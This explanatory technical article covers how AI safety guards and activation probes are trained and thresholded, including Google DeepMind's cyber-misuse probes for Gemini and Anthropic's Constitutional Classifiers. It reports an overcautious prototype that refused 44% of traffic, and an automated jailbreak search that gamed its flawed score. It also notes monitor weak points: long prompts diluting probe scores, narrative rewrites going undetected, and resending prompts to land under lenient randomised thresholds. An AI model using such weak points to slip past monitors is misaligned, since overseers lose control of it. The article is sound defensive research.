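The method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* would not need sampling when the model's probabilities are known, and a test on image classification allows a clean comparison.

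In an ImageNet experiment, training with cross-entropy steadily improved a network's accuracy, while training the same network on a reward for the right class made no real progress from its low starting accuracy, even with many samples per image. A guard choosing between two verdicts starts with a much higher chance of being right than a classifier choosing among a thousand classes, so it should get stuck only on prompts it confidently misjudges.

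### When the guard reasons before answering

A guard that gives its verdict immediately has no need of sampling, because p can be read from its logits. Some newer guards write out their reasoning first, and the verdict depends on what they write. The probability of "unsafe" is then a sum over every reasoning text that could precede it:

p = sum over all texts z of (probability of z) × (1 if z leads to "unsafe", otherwise 0)

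With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute this sum or its cross-entropy, and a developer can only sample texts and count the verdicts.

Supervised training avoids the sum over reasoning texts by using one text per prompt, usually written by a stronger model, and minimising the cross-entropy of that text and the verdict together. One text can't be more probable than all the texts that lead to the same verdict combined, so this loss is an upper bound on the cross-entropy of the verdict. The bound is loose because most of the loss comes from the wording of the reasoning. Reinforcement learning doesn't need example reasoning and can reward any reasoning that ends in the right verdict.

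*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* offers a compromise that averages the updates over only the right answers instead of all samples. As the number of samples grows, this approaches the cross-entropy gradient. With eight samples and p = 0.01, it raises the average slope from 0.0099 to about 0.08. However, the tests with sampled reasoning were on mathematics, not guard models.

### GuardReasoner: preferences between right and wrong answers

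In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used a method between supervised training and reinforcement learning. They gave GPT-4o about 127,000 labelled examples and had it write reasoning that led to each known label. They then used cross-entropy to train Llama models of three sizes on the reasoning and labels.

For the second stage, the trained guard answered each example several times. Examples with both right and wrong answers counted as hard, and each supplied a pair consisting of one right and one wrong answer. Three more guards, trained on different parts of the data, supplied further hard examples. The guard then learned to prefer the right answer in each pair by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

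−α · ln σ(β · [ln(P(right)/P₀(right)) − ln(P(wrong)/P₀(wrong))])

Here σ is the sigmoid, P is the probability that the guard assigns to a whole answer, P₀ is its value before this stage, and β is a constant. This is the logistic loss again, applied to a comparison between two fixed texts, so the developer can compute its gradient exactly. At the start P equals P₀, and the slope with respect to the quantity inside the sigmoid is α/2 for every pair, however rare the right answer was. But an example still provides no pair if every sampled answer is wrong.

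The weight α ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and is higher for examples with more wrong answers. It doesn't distinguish misses from false blocks.

| Model size | F1 without reasoning | F1 after supervised reasoning | F1 after the preference stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 70.7 | 78.6 | 77.2 |
| 3 billion | 78.1 | 80.0 | 80.8 |
| 8 billion | 66.1 | 80.4 | 81.1 |

These are averages over six sets of prompts. The preference stage raised the two larger models' scores by less than one point and lowered the smallest model's by 1.4 points. Supervised reasoning helped more, though the gain for the largest model is probably inflated, because that model reached 74.3 without reasoning when trained on only one of the four source datasets. Since F1 combines both errors, the results don't show whether H or B improved.

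### RSafe: a reward and no supervised stage

Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RSafe*, skipped supervised training. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, told it to reason about a list of safety policies, and applied GRPO to about 10,000 public examples. The reward is

α · (1 if the format is right) + (1 − α) · (1 if the format and the verdict are both right)

A miss and a false block lose the same amount.

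Zheng and colleagues report accuracy and F1, from which one can recover the two kinds of error. The harmful prompts that a guard catches, as a share of all prompts, equal

F1 · (1 − accuracy) / (2 · (1 − F1))

The table uses this to compare RSafe with the same model before reinforcement learning. The figures are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

| Test set | Change in misses per 10,000 prompts | Change in false blocks per 10,000 prompts |
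|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | −50 | −40 |
| OpenAI Moderation | −80 | +70 |
| Aegis | −280 | about 0 |

On ToxicChat, where about 7% of prompts are toxic, H rose from roughly 75% to 82% and B from 96.3% to 96.7%. On the OpenAI set, the guard mostly traded one kind of error for the other, and lowering its threshold might have done the same. The baseline had not been trained as a guard, so these gains don't show that a reward works better than supervised training.

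### Three methods on the same prompts

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Paved with True Intents*. They collected 1,275 difficult prompts, had people label each one and describe what the user wanted, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on them in several ways.

| Training | Average F1 on five test sets |
|---|---|
| None, instructions only | 0.749 |
| Supervised, on intent and label | 0.792 |
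| Preference pairs, after supervised training | 0.812 |
| GRPO, reward for the right label | 0.818 |
| GRPO, reward for the right label and intent | 0.836 |

The label reward is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, whether the guard passes a harmful prompt or rejects a benign one. In the last row, a second model also judges whether the stated intent matches the human description, and a poor match cuts the reward to a tenth.

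With the label reward alone, GRPO scores 2.6 points higher than supervised training. Some of that gain may come from reasoning, because the GRPO guards reason before they answer, while the supervised guard only states the intent. The preference result is weaker than it looks, because Ferrao and colleagues trained ten versions on different sets of pairs and chose the best on validation data. The ten averaged only 0.795.

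They report F1 rather than H and B, but they also examined the supervised guard's errors. On WildGuardTest, which has many disguised prompts, 69% of its errors were misses. On ToxicChat, about 131 of its 252 errors (52%) were false blocks, and GRPO corrected 71 of them. The 71 doesn't account for any new errors GRPO introduced, although F1 on ToxicChat rose from 0.664 to 0.743.

Starting with supervised training hurt performance. The supervised guard had learned to answer without the reasoning that the reward required, so it earned almost no reward for several epochs. It eventually reached 0.826, below the 0.836 reached by starting from the untrained model. A supervised stage helps only if it teaches the kind of answer that the reward will later score. Ferrao and colleagues also tried a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose answers all have the same reward and samples again. It rejected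 whole batches and ended training early, though the guard still reached 0.824.

Other developers mostly keep the supervised stage. For *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) first trained with cross-entropy on 80,000 examples, a third of which included reasoning, and then used GRPO on 11,000. *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025), which extends GuardReasoner to images, and *AdaGuard* (2026), which checks AI agents against user-written policies, follow the same order.

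Reinforcement learning doesn't always improve a guard model. When Sreedhar and colleagues applied GRPO to the examples that their supervised guard found difficult, F1 rose on some tests but fell overall, while more supervised training with extra copies of those examples gained about half a point. Their guard had already learned from the reasoning of a much larger model, which may have left little to gain. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) also tested GRPO, but released a guard trained only with supervision, to keep it fast and simple.

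### Weighting the two errors in the reward

A reward can also weight misses and false blocks differently. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the model either closes an alert or sends it to a human. The reward for closing an alert is 1 if it is a false alarm and −1 if it is a real attack. The reward for sending it to a human is 0.5 if it is an attack and 0 otherwise. If an alert is an attack with probability q, the expected reward is 1 − 2q for closing it and 0.5q for sending it to a human, so closing has the higher expected reward when q is below 0.4. Making the better choice adds 1.5 to the reward for an attack and 1 for a false alarm, so the cutoff is 1/(1 + 1.5), the same as for cross-entropy with a class weight of 1.5 on attacks.

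In the two GRPO runs above, the model correctly closed 94–95% of false alarms, but it also wrongly closed 14–17% of attacks of familiar types and 57–68% of attacks of types left out of training. For one of the omitted types, misuse of emergency access, it wrongly closed 41 to 55 of 56 alerts after GRPO, compared with 25 after one round of supervised training and 10 after two. The paper suggests, but does not claim to have shown, that GRPO moves a model towards the operating point its reward favours.

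Such weights can cancel out in GRPO. All the answers in a group concern the same prompt, so they share the same correct label. If right verdicts on harmful prompts earn 10 instead of 1, the group's rewards and their standard deviation are both ten times as large. Hoover and colleagues divide by the standard deviation, which removes the weight and returns the cutoff to 0.5. The weight remains in the version that Zheng and colleagues use, because it only subtracts the average. A developer who divides by the standard deviation can instead weight the loss after that step, or change the mix of training prompts.

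Changing the balance between the two rates after training is harder than with cross-entropy. If a kind of prompt is harmful with probability η and the guard answers "unsafe" with probability p, expected accuracy is ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p). This is a straight line in p, so the best p is 1 whenever η is above 0.5. As with the hinge loss, prompts that are 60% and 99% likely to be harmful move towards the same score, so no threshold can separate them. If the guard reasons before giving its verdict, its score also takes a lot of computation to measure. A developer can sample eight reasoning texts and use the share that end in "unsafe", but this gives only nine possible scores and takes eight times as much computation.

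## Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini: a threshold set by weighting errors

A developer who trains a classifier with cross-entropy can wait until after training to decide how many false blocks are worth one miss, then set the threshold by counting errors on fresh prompts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this for prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on its public Gemini models.

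A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the internal activations of the model it protects, in this case Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini computes these activations anyway when it processes a prompt, so running the probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have a language model classify the prompt. Cyber misuse is hard for any classifier to detect because attackers' requests look much like those of people defending their own systems, and somewhat like everyday programming questions.

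### Cross-entropy for the weights, counted errors for the rest

Kramár and colleagues take activations from a layer halfway through Gemini, which gives one list of numbers per token. A small network transforms each list, and the probe combines the results over all tokens into one logit. Training fits the network's many thousands of weights by gradient descent on plain cross-entropy. About 62% of the 3,175 training prompts are attacks, so the probe's scores are too high for the risk of real prompts, and the threshold has to correct for this.

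They trained each design of probe 100 times from different random starting weights, known as seeds, and kept the seed with the lowest weighted error on separate validation prompts. The threshold minimises the same quantity:

weighted error = sum of (weight × error rate) / sum of weights

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Blocking ordinary prompts | 50 |
| Missing attacks | 5 |
| Blocking benign security questions | 2 |

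The weighted error has no useful gradient, but the seed and threshold can be chosen without one. There are only 100 seeds to compare, and a sweep finds the best threshold, as with the seven prompts.

According to their overview of the data, only short ordinary prompts and short attacks enter the validation error. The threshold therefore minimises

(50 × false positive rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55

The weight of 2 does not affect the threshold. Kramár and colleagues use it only to compute a weighted error on their test sets, which do include benign security questions.

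### What weights of 50 and 5 imply

Suppose a probe has two candidate thresholds, with these invented error rates:

| Threshold | False positive rate | Miss rate | Weighted error | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 0.5% | 8% | 1.18% | 4.25% |
| Lower | 1.0% | 4% | 1.27% | 2.5% |

The higher threshold is better under this weighting, although its unweighted average error is much worse. Lowering the threshold raises the false positive rate by half a percentage point. To justify that, it would have to catch at least five percentage points more of the attacks, but it catches only four more.

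The exchange rate of ten to one is also the cutoff for the likelihood ratio, so the ideal guard blocks x when L(x) is above 10. In the earlier example with four kinds of prompt, it would block open requests for something dangerous. It would do equally well blocking or passing dangerous stories, which have a ratio of exactly 10.

The weights apply to error rates, not to individual prompts, so a tenfold weight on false positives doesn't mean that one false block counts as much as ten misses. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, then in a million prompts, one percentage point of false positives is 9,990 blocked benign prompts, while one percentage point of misses is 10 attacks. With the tenfold weight, one missed attack therefore counts as much as about 100 false blocks. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the figure is about 1,000. A developer who weights rates can choose a threshold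 without estimating the base rate of attacks, but needs that estimate to work out how many false blocks are equivalent to one miss.

Kramár and colleagues reason that attacks are very rare (they write "true negatives", presumably a slip), that the probe should almost never block ordinary prompts, and that occasionally blocking a benign security question is acceptable. The weight of 2 is so lenient that, for a kind of prompt ordinary users never send, blocking lowers the weighted test error even if the prompt is up to 2.5 times as common among benign security questions as among attacks.

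They also sometimes used a hard limit on the false positive rate, but found it "too confusing due to discontinuities". A 1% limit, for example, accepts a probe with a false positive rate of 0.99% and rejects one with 1.01%, though the difference could be two of their 8,283 ordinary validation prompts. Two prompts change the weighted error by about 0.02 percentage points.

### Searching over seeds and designs

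Picking the best of 100 seeds lowered the weighted test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points across ten designs, and by 0.3 points for the median design. For one linear probe, it raised the error from 8.4% to 8.6%. The choice of design mattered more than the choice of seed. With the median seed, the error was 6.4% for a linear probe that averages over tokens and 2.7% for the design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments.

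A seed can do well on validation prompts by luck, or because those prompts don't test its weaknesses. For a standard attention probe, the chosen seed had a test error of 3.5%, while the best of the 100 seeds had 1.8%. The validation prompts are all short, so they probably couldn't show which seeds would do well on long ones.

They also searched for new designs with AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the ones that score well. It tried about 2,500 designs, using counted errors only to choose which to keep. Each design still learned its weights by gradient descent on cross-entropy, and the best one added terms to the loss that discourage large or redundant weights.

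This search came early in the project and scored a design by its largest weighted error rate instead of the sum. The multipliers were 200 for blocking ordinary prompts, 40 for blocking long benign prompts, 6.7 for blocking benign security questions, and 4 for missing short or long attacks. Suppose a design blocks 0.1% of ordinary prompts and misses 10% of short attacks, and its other weighted errors are small. The weighted rates are 20% and 40%, so the score is 40%. Blocking fewer ordinary prompts wouldn't lower that score, but reducing either error would lower a sum.

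On the measure used in its search, AlphaEvolve cut the attention probe's test error by about half. The final weighted test error fell less, from 3.53% to 2.53%. Kramár and colleagues think part of the early progress came from lucky seeds, and they reduced the noise by running several seeds per design. The score used in the search also included some long prompts, unlike the scores used for the other designs. Direct search will also exploit flaws in a score. When they used AlphaEvolve to write jailbreaks, the score counted a missing response as a success, so the search sometimes produced prompts long enough to crash the server.

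### How the probes compare with Gemini

The table shows error rates on five of the nine test sets, followed by the weighted test error over all nine. The first row gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify prompts. The selected probe and the two other probes were trained only on short prompts.

| Classifier | Short ordinary prompts blocked | Short security questions blocked | Short attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts blocked | Long attacks missed | Test error |
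|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 8.58% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 2.04% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.07% | 9.98% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 1.12% | 6.04% | 9.51% | 82.14% | 0.0% | 38.14% |

The selected probe and Flash miss the same share of short attacks. The probe blocks more than twice as many ordinary prompts as Flash, but fewer than half as many benign security questions. It misses 2.41% of known jailbreaks, while Flash misses 8.74%. Flash is better at attacks that unfold over several turns, missing 13.51% while the probe misses 26.25%, perhaps because the probe's training set included only 41 such attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as narratives, the probe missed 42.46% and Flash 20.65%.

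These results are quite uncertain. All the reported rates for benign multi-turn conversations about security are multiples of 1/61, so Flash's 19.67% and the probe's 11.48% probably represent 12 and 7 conversations out of 61. The probes' test errors also vary with the seeds. Kramár and colleagues estimate that if they repeated the whole procedure with new seeds, the selected probe would beat the standard attention probe more than 99% of the time, but AlphaEvolve's design only 51% of the time. They write that one variant of the selected probe outperforms all the language models, but its reported test error, 2.50%, is higher than that of Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%).

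Flash returns only a verdict, so it has no threshold to adjust. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other sets of instructions, and none produced both fewer false positives and fewer misses than the original.

### The same probe with a different weight on misses

An earlier version of the metric gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5. Kramár and colleagues found the resulting miss rates far too high and changed the weight once. They publish both sets of results.

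| Selected probe | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio needed to block | 10 | 50 |
| Short ordinary prompts blocked | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Short security questions blocked | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.41% | 7.67% |
| Test error | 2.64% | 0.88% |
| Test error of Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 1.32% |

Raising the weight on missed attacks from 1 to 5 made the probe catch about 8 percentage points more of the short attacks and block half a percentage point more of the ordinary prompts. The ratio between these increases is about 17 to 1, which is, as expected, between the ratios of 10 and 50 that the two sets of weights imply. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, about 12% of the prompts the probe blocked would be attacks with the higher weight, and about 28% with the lower one.

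The probe's two test errors use different weights, so they can't be compared with each other, but each can be compared with Flash's error in the same column. Flash has the lower weighted error when misses count 5, but the probe does when they count 1. Flash's error rates are the same in both cases, whereas the probe's threshold changes to suit the weights. Whether a probe that uses little compute can replace a language model here therefore depends on the weight given to misses, which Kramár and colleagues chose by judgement.

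### Why some thresholds failed on very long prompts

The threshold is fitted to short prompts, but the long test prompts average over 900,000 tokens, mostly program code. The threshold works on long prompts only if length has little effect on the score, and length had a large effect for several designs.

The simplest linear probe averages a value over all tokens. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 100-token attack makes up about 0.01% of the tokens averaged. This probe missed 99.13% of the long-context attacks.

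An attention probe takes a weighted average over a prompt's tokens and learns to give suspicious tokens more weight. If each attack token has 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, 100 attack tokens have about 99% of the total weight in a prompt with 900 ordinary tokens, but only 10% in a prompt with 900,000. Kramár and colleagues describe the attention probe as overtriggering on long prompts, but in their results it blocked no long ordinary prompts and missed 87.88% of the long attacks. This suggests that the ordinary tokens diluted the attacks instead.

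MultiMax, one of their new designs, avoids dilution by taking the highest value over all tokens. It has several heads, each of which scores the tokens in its own way, and it adds up the heads' maximums. But a longer prompt gives every head more chances to find a high value by accident. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the formula for such repeated chances: if each has probability p of a false alarm and they are independent, the probability of at least one in n is

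1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 0.3% of benign 1,000-token prompts contain a token above the threshold. A benign prompt of 900,000 tokens is as long as 900 of these, so if its 1,000-token segments were independent, it would exceed the threshold with probability 1 − 0.997⁹⁰⁰, or 93%. Real tokens are not independent, and the increase can be much smaller. MultiMax with 20 heads blocked 82.14% of the long ordinary prompts, but a version with 10 heads blocked 7.76%.

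The selected probe computes an attention-weighted average in every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. Suppose an ordinary prompt has one token with a value of 8 among zeros, and an attack has ten consecutive tokens with a value of 3. A plain maximum would wrongly rank the ordinary prompt above the attack, 8 to 3. With equal weights inside each window, the highest averages are 0.8 for the ordinary prompt and 3 for the attack, which is the right order. The rest of the prompt doesn't dilute the attack's score, however long it is.

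An attention probe trained directly on long prompts also works. It had the lowest test error of any probe, 2.38%, but training it took 22 times as many resources. A developer could instead keep the short training prompts and set a separate threshold for long inputs, but would still need long prompts for validation.

Later work at the company Reflection AI set the threshold on long interactions from the start. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on agent sessions with a median length of 18,600 tokens. They allowed at most 5% of benign validation sessions to trigger an alert at any point, rather than weighting errors. They counted whole sessions because a single false alert can interrupt one. At that threshold, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 benign coding sessions, the longest of which had 1.02 million tokens,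 and 5.73% of a set of benign cybersecurity requests. The false-positive rate therefore still depended heavily on the kind of benign input.

A threshold can miss its target even when length doesn't change. In one of Gao's tests on agents, thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate at or below 10% gave rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases.

### Two thresholds and a second opinion

With two thresholds, a developer can ask for a second opinion on the prompts about which the probe is unsure. Anthropic had already found probes effective as the first stage of such a system. Kramár and colleagues use this rule, where t₀ is the lower threshold and t₁ the higher:

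- if the score is at most t₀, pass the prompt
- if the score is at least t₁, block it
- if the score is in between, let a language model decide

Such a cascade can make fewer errors than either classifier alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 920 of 1,000 prompts have extreme scores and 80 fall between the thresholds.

| | Errors on 920 extreme scores | Errors on 80 uncertain scores | Total | Language model calls |
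|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 4 | 22 | 26 | 0 |
| Language model alone | 12 | 8 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Cascade | 4 | 8 | 12 | 80 |

The cascade reduces errors because the two classifiers make different mistakes. In the results for Gemini, sending too many prompts to the language model raised the error again. If the language model were better at every score, sending it more prompts would always reduce errors, and the cascade would only save money.

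Flash alone had a weighted error of 2.04%. The cascade of the selected probe and Flash had a lower error at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, which corresponds to sending about 2% of prompts to Flash if the uncertain prompts are of average length. The cascade with the lowest error sent more, though Kramár and colleagues give the share as 8% in some places and 3% in others. Most of the confidence intervals overlap. Kramár and colleagues also drew the curve from results on the test data, so its best point may look slightly better than it is.

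Flash was also a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level, even though the comparison treated Pro's reasoning tokens as free. Results might differ with newer models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list several later generations, including Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026.

The best band between the two thresholds is usually lopsided around the best single threshold, because the two sides involve different errors with different weights. Placing the two thresholds at equal distances from the best single one is the simplest method, but it usually misses the best band. With 8,766 short validation prompts, there are about 38 million possible pairs of thresholds, so a faster method than trying every pair is useful.

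### Randomising between thresholds

Each pair of thresholds gives one combination of weighted error and share of prompts sent to the language model, and there may be gaps between the best combinations. Suppose pair A sends 2% of prompts and has an error of 2.2%, while pair B sends 8% and has an error of 1.6%. A developer who can send at most 5% could use A for a random half of the prompts and B for the other half. On average this sends 5% and has an error of 1.9%. Other proportions give the other points on the straight line between A and B.

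If a pair sends 5% of prompts but has an error of 2.0%, the mixture is better and the developer can ignore that pair. Randomising replaces dents in a curve with straight lines, so the best available curve is the lower convex hull of all the points, which is the shape of a string pulled tight beneath them.

A guard with one threshold can use the same method. In the example with four kinds of prompt, one operating point has H = 50% with 1% false positives, and the next has H = 80% with 4%. Using the first for two thirds of prompts and the second for one third gives H = 60% with 2% false positives, which no single threshold achieves.

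Kramár and colleagues compute the whole curve for a cascade by starting with the language model judging every prompt, then moving prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range. The probe passes the lowest-scoring prompts and blocks the highest-scoring ones. What happens at one end doesn't affect the errors at the other, so the researchers can take the convex hull of each end's error curve separately. They then repeatedly extend whichever end adds the least error per language model call avoided. This requires sorting the scores once and merging two lists. The core of the method came from Gemini 3.0 Pro DeepThink and other language models, and the researchers checked and edited it.

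A developer who only wants the lowest error doesn't need to randomise. Mixing two pairs gives an average of their errors, which can't be lower than the lower of the two. Randomising helps when a fixed budget falls between two pairs.

As with a random mixture of models, an attacker can resend a blocked prompt until it falls under the more lenient pair of thresholds. Kramár and colleagues mention assigning a fixed share of queries to each pair without drawing random numbers, but an attacker would still benefit if repeated attempts fell under different pairs. With a single pair, the probe gives the same prompt the same score each time, so the verdict can change only if the prompt changes or if the language model answers differently on a prompt the probe is uncertain about.

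## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: a threshold set by a refusal budget

Anthropic uses guards to protect Claude, its family of language models, against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It decides in advance what share of ordinary conversations a guard may refuse, sets the threshold to reach that share, and then tries to make the guard catch as many attacks as possible. Google DeepMind, by contrast, weighted the two errors and accepted the resulting false positive rate.

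*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version. The classifiers are named after the constitution used to generate their training data, a list of rules in plain English that sets out which content is harmful and which is harmless. For example, it lists acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. A language model writes examples of both kinds, which are then translated, paraphrased and disguised. Developers can change what the classifiers block by editing the rules and generating new data. One classifier read the user's prompt, and another read Claude's answer as it appeared and could stop it partway.

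### From 44% of traffic to 0.38%

Sharma and colleagues set the prototype's thresholds for robustness, with no limit on refusals, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. They paid outsiders to attack it (red-teaming). In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, none of the roughly 183 active participants submitted a jailbreak that drew reasonably detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype refused too many requests for any company to deploy it.

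For the next version, they capped false positives. With two classifiers there are two thresholds, so they tried combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits:

- at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT
- at most 5% false positives on single-turn WildChat prompts
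- at most 5 points of extra refusals on OR-Bench, the collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous

On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the new classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Because the count is small, the true figure could be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The refusal rate fell from 44% partly because the new constitution covered only chemical weapons, a narrower subject than the prototype's. Classifiers built with the improved methods and a constitution for the prototype's wider subject refused about 1.74% of traffic.

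### How a budget differs from a weighting

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a simpler rule in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They ran a classifier on WildChat and chose the threshold at which it refused 0.1% of conversations. With 100,000 conversations, for example, they would sort the scores from highest to lowest and put the threshold just below the hundredth score. The rule requires no harmful prompts, no labels and no judgement about how many false blocks equal one miss.

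The two methods respond differently when a developer improves the guard. In this invented example, one percentage point of false positives counts as much as ten points of misses, as it did in Google DeepMind's weighting.

| | Old guard | New guard |
|---|---|---|
| H at 0.1% false positives | 60% | 85% |
| H at 0.5% false positives | 80% | 88% |
| Point chosen by the weighting | 0.5% false positives, H = 80% | 0.1% false positives, H = 85% |
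| Point chosen by a 0.1% budget | 0.1% false positives, H = 60% | 0.1% false positives, H = 85% |

The upgrade mostly reduces false blocks under the weighting, but under the budget users see as many refusals as before and the only gain is that more attacks are caught.

A shared budget also makes guards easier to compare, because if they all refuse the same share of ordinary conversations, only their robustness differs. Their ranking can reverse at a different budget, though, because their ROC curves can cross.

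The main weakness of a budget is that a guard can meet it while catching very little. In the earlier example with four kinds of prompt, open requests for something dangerous make up 1% of benign prompts. A 0.1% budget would let the guard block only a tenth of those requests, giving H = 5%. Developers who use a budget therefore have to measure robustness separately.

A low refusal budget also requires a large sample. With 10,000 conversations, the threshold would depend on the ten or so highest scores, and the true refusal rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the budget.

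### Labels for whole exchanges, scores for every token

In the 2026 systems, an exchange classifier replaces the separate prompt and answer classifiers. It judges the prompt first and then keeps judging as Claude answers, with the prompt still in view. The cheapest one is a linear probe on Claude's activations, which computes a logit for each token t:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

Here ψ_t is the list of activations from every layer at that token, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model, would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations.

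The probe needs a score at every token so that the system can stop a harmful answer before Claude completes it. But each training label covers a whole exchange. Imagine two exchanges, A and B, that open with the same harmless text, after which only A turns harmful. Plain cross-entropy applies A's label to every token of A and B's label to every token of B. If the probe gives the shared opening a probability p of harm, the loss on the opening is

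−ln p − ln(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.5, so training pushes the score of a harmless opening towards 0.5. That is a correct forecast of how the exchange will end, but the probe is supposed to detect harm that has already appeared.

Cunningham and colleagues make two changes. They average the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

If one of sixteen tokens has a logit of 8 and the rest have −4, the average is −3.25, so an isolated spike doesn't count as harm. Sixteen tokens that each have a logit of 3 average 3. After training, the classifier instead uses a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

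They also weight the cross-entropy at each position by a softmax of the averaged logits:

L = sum over t of w_t · CE(y, σ(z̄_t))

w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / (sum over all positions s of e^(z̄_s/τ))

where y is the label of the whole exchange, σ is the sigmoid and τ is a temperature, which they set to 1. A very low temperature puts all the weight on the highest score, and a very high one weights every position equally.

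As an example, we can treat the opening and ending of exchanges A and B as one position each, with a logit of 0 for the opening, 5 for A's ending and −5 for B's. Under plain cross-entropy, A pushes the opening's logit up with a force of 0.5 and B pushes it down with the same force, so the two cancel. With the softmax weights, the opening gets only 0.7% of the weight in A, where the ending scores much higher, but 99.3% in B. If we treat the weights as constants, the upward push is 0.003 and the downward push is 0.497, so training lowers the opening's logit.

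The weighting also changes which mistakes produce a large loss. The next table gives the loss for a three-position exchange with averaged logits of −4, −4 and 2.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.72 | 0.15 |
| Benign | 0.72 | 2.12 |

Equal weights penalise the probe mainly for low scores on the harmless part of a harmful exchange, while softmax weights penalise it mainly for one high score in a benign exchange. Softmax weights suit the system because a single score above the threshold stops the answer. The probe can't avoid the penalty by giving low scores everywhere, since the weights always sum to 1. If all three logits in a harmful exchange were −4, the loss would be 4.02.

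Many small weights can still add up in a long exchange. With 990 positions at −4 and ten at 2, the 990 together have about a fifth of the total weight.

The 2025 answer classifier instead used a loss that, over the course of training, gradually replaced each token's probability with the highest probability up to that token. This also reflects how a single flag stops the answer, but it can make training unstable because only the highest-scoring token then receives a gradient.

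Cunningham and colleagues compared these losses on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose data had not been used in training. Probes trained with neither averaging nor softmax weights let the most attacks succeed. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best, also beating the 2025 loss. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones. Probes that used all layers let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, fewer than those that used any smaller selection of layers.

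Every probe in these tests refused 0.1% of WildChat, so none could look better simply by blocking more ordinary conversations. But an equal rate on WildChat does not guarantee an equal rate elsewhere, and the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### Why the first stage may flag 5.5% of traffic

In the final system of 2026, the probe reads every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. For these, the system computes

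final logit = 0.55 · (probe's logit) + 0.45 · (classifier's logit)

Cunningham and colleagues tried this in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which scores live traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so more than 99% of escalated exchanges would have continued normally.

A false positive by the probe uses extra computation but does not itself cause a refusal, so the probe's threshold can be far lower than a 0.1% refusal budget would allow. It also needs to be low, because the second classifier never reads the exchanges that the probe passes, so the whole system's H can't exceed the share of harmful exchanges that the probe escalates. Unlike Google DeepMind's cascade, this one has no upper threshold above which the probe blocks on its own.

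Compute limits how much traffic a cascade can escalate. An earlier cascade used a small language model as its first stage, which needed about a third as much compute as the second, and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, that cascade uses 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 units on average. A probe uses almost no compute, so a cascade that starts with one and escalates 5.5% of traffic uses about 0.055 units, or an eighth as much. This matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

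Keeping the probe's logit in the final score also improves accuracy. The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less on how to rank red-team exchanges than two separate classifiers did, which suggests they make different mistakes. Fewer attacks succeeded against the two combined than against either alone. The researchers chose the mixing weights on the test data, which slightly favoured the combinations, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

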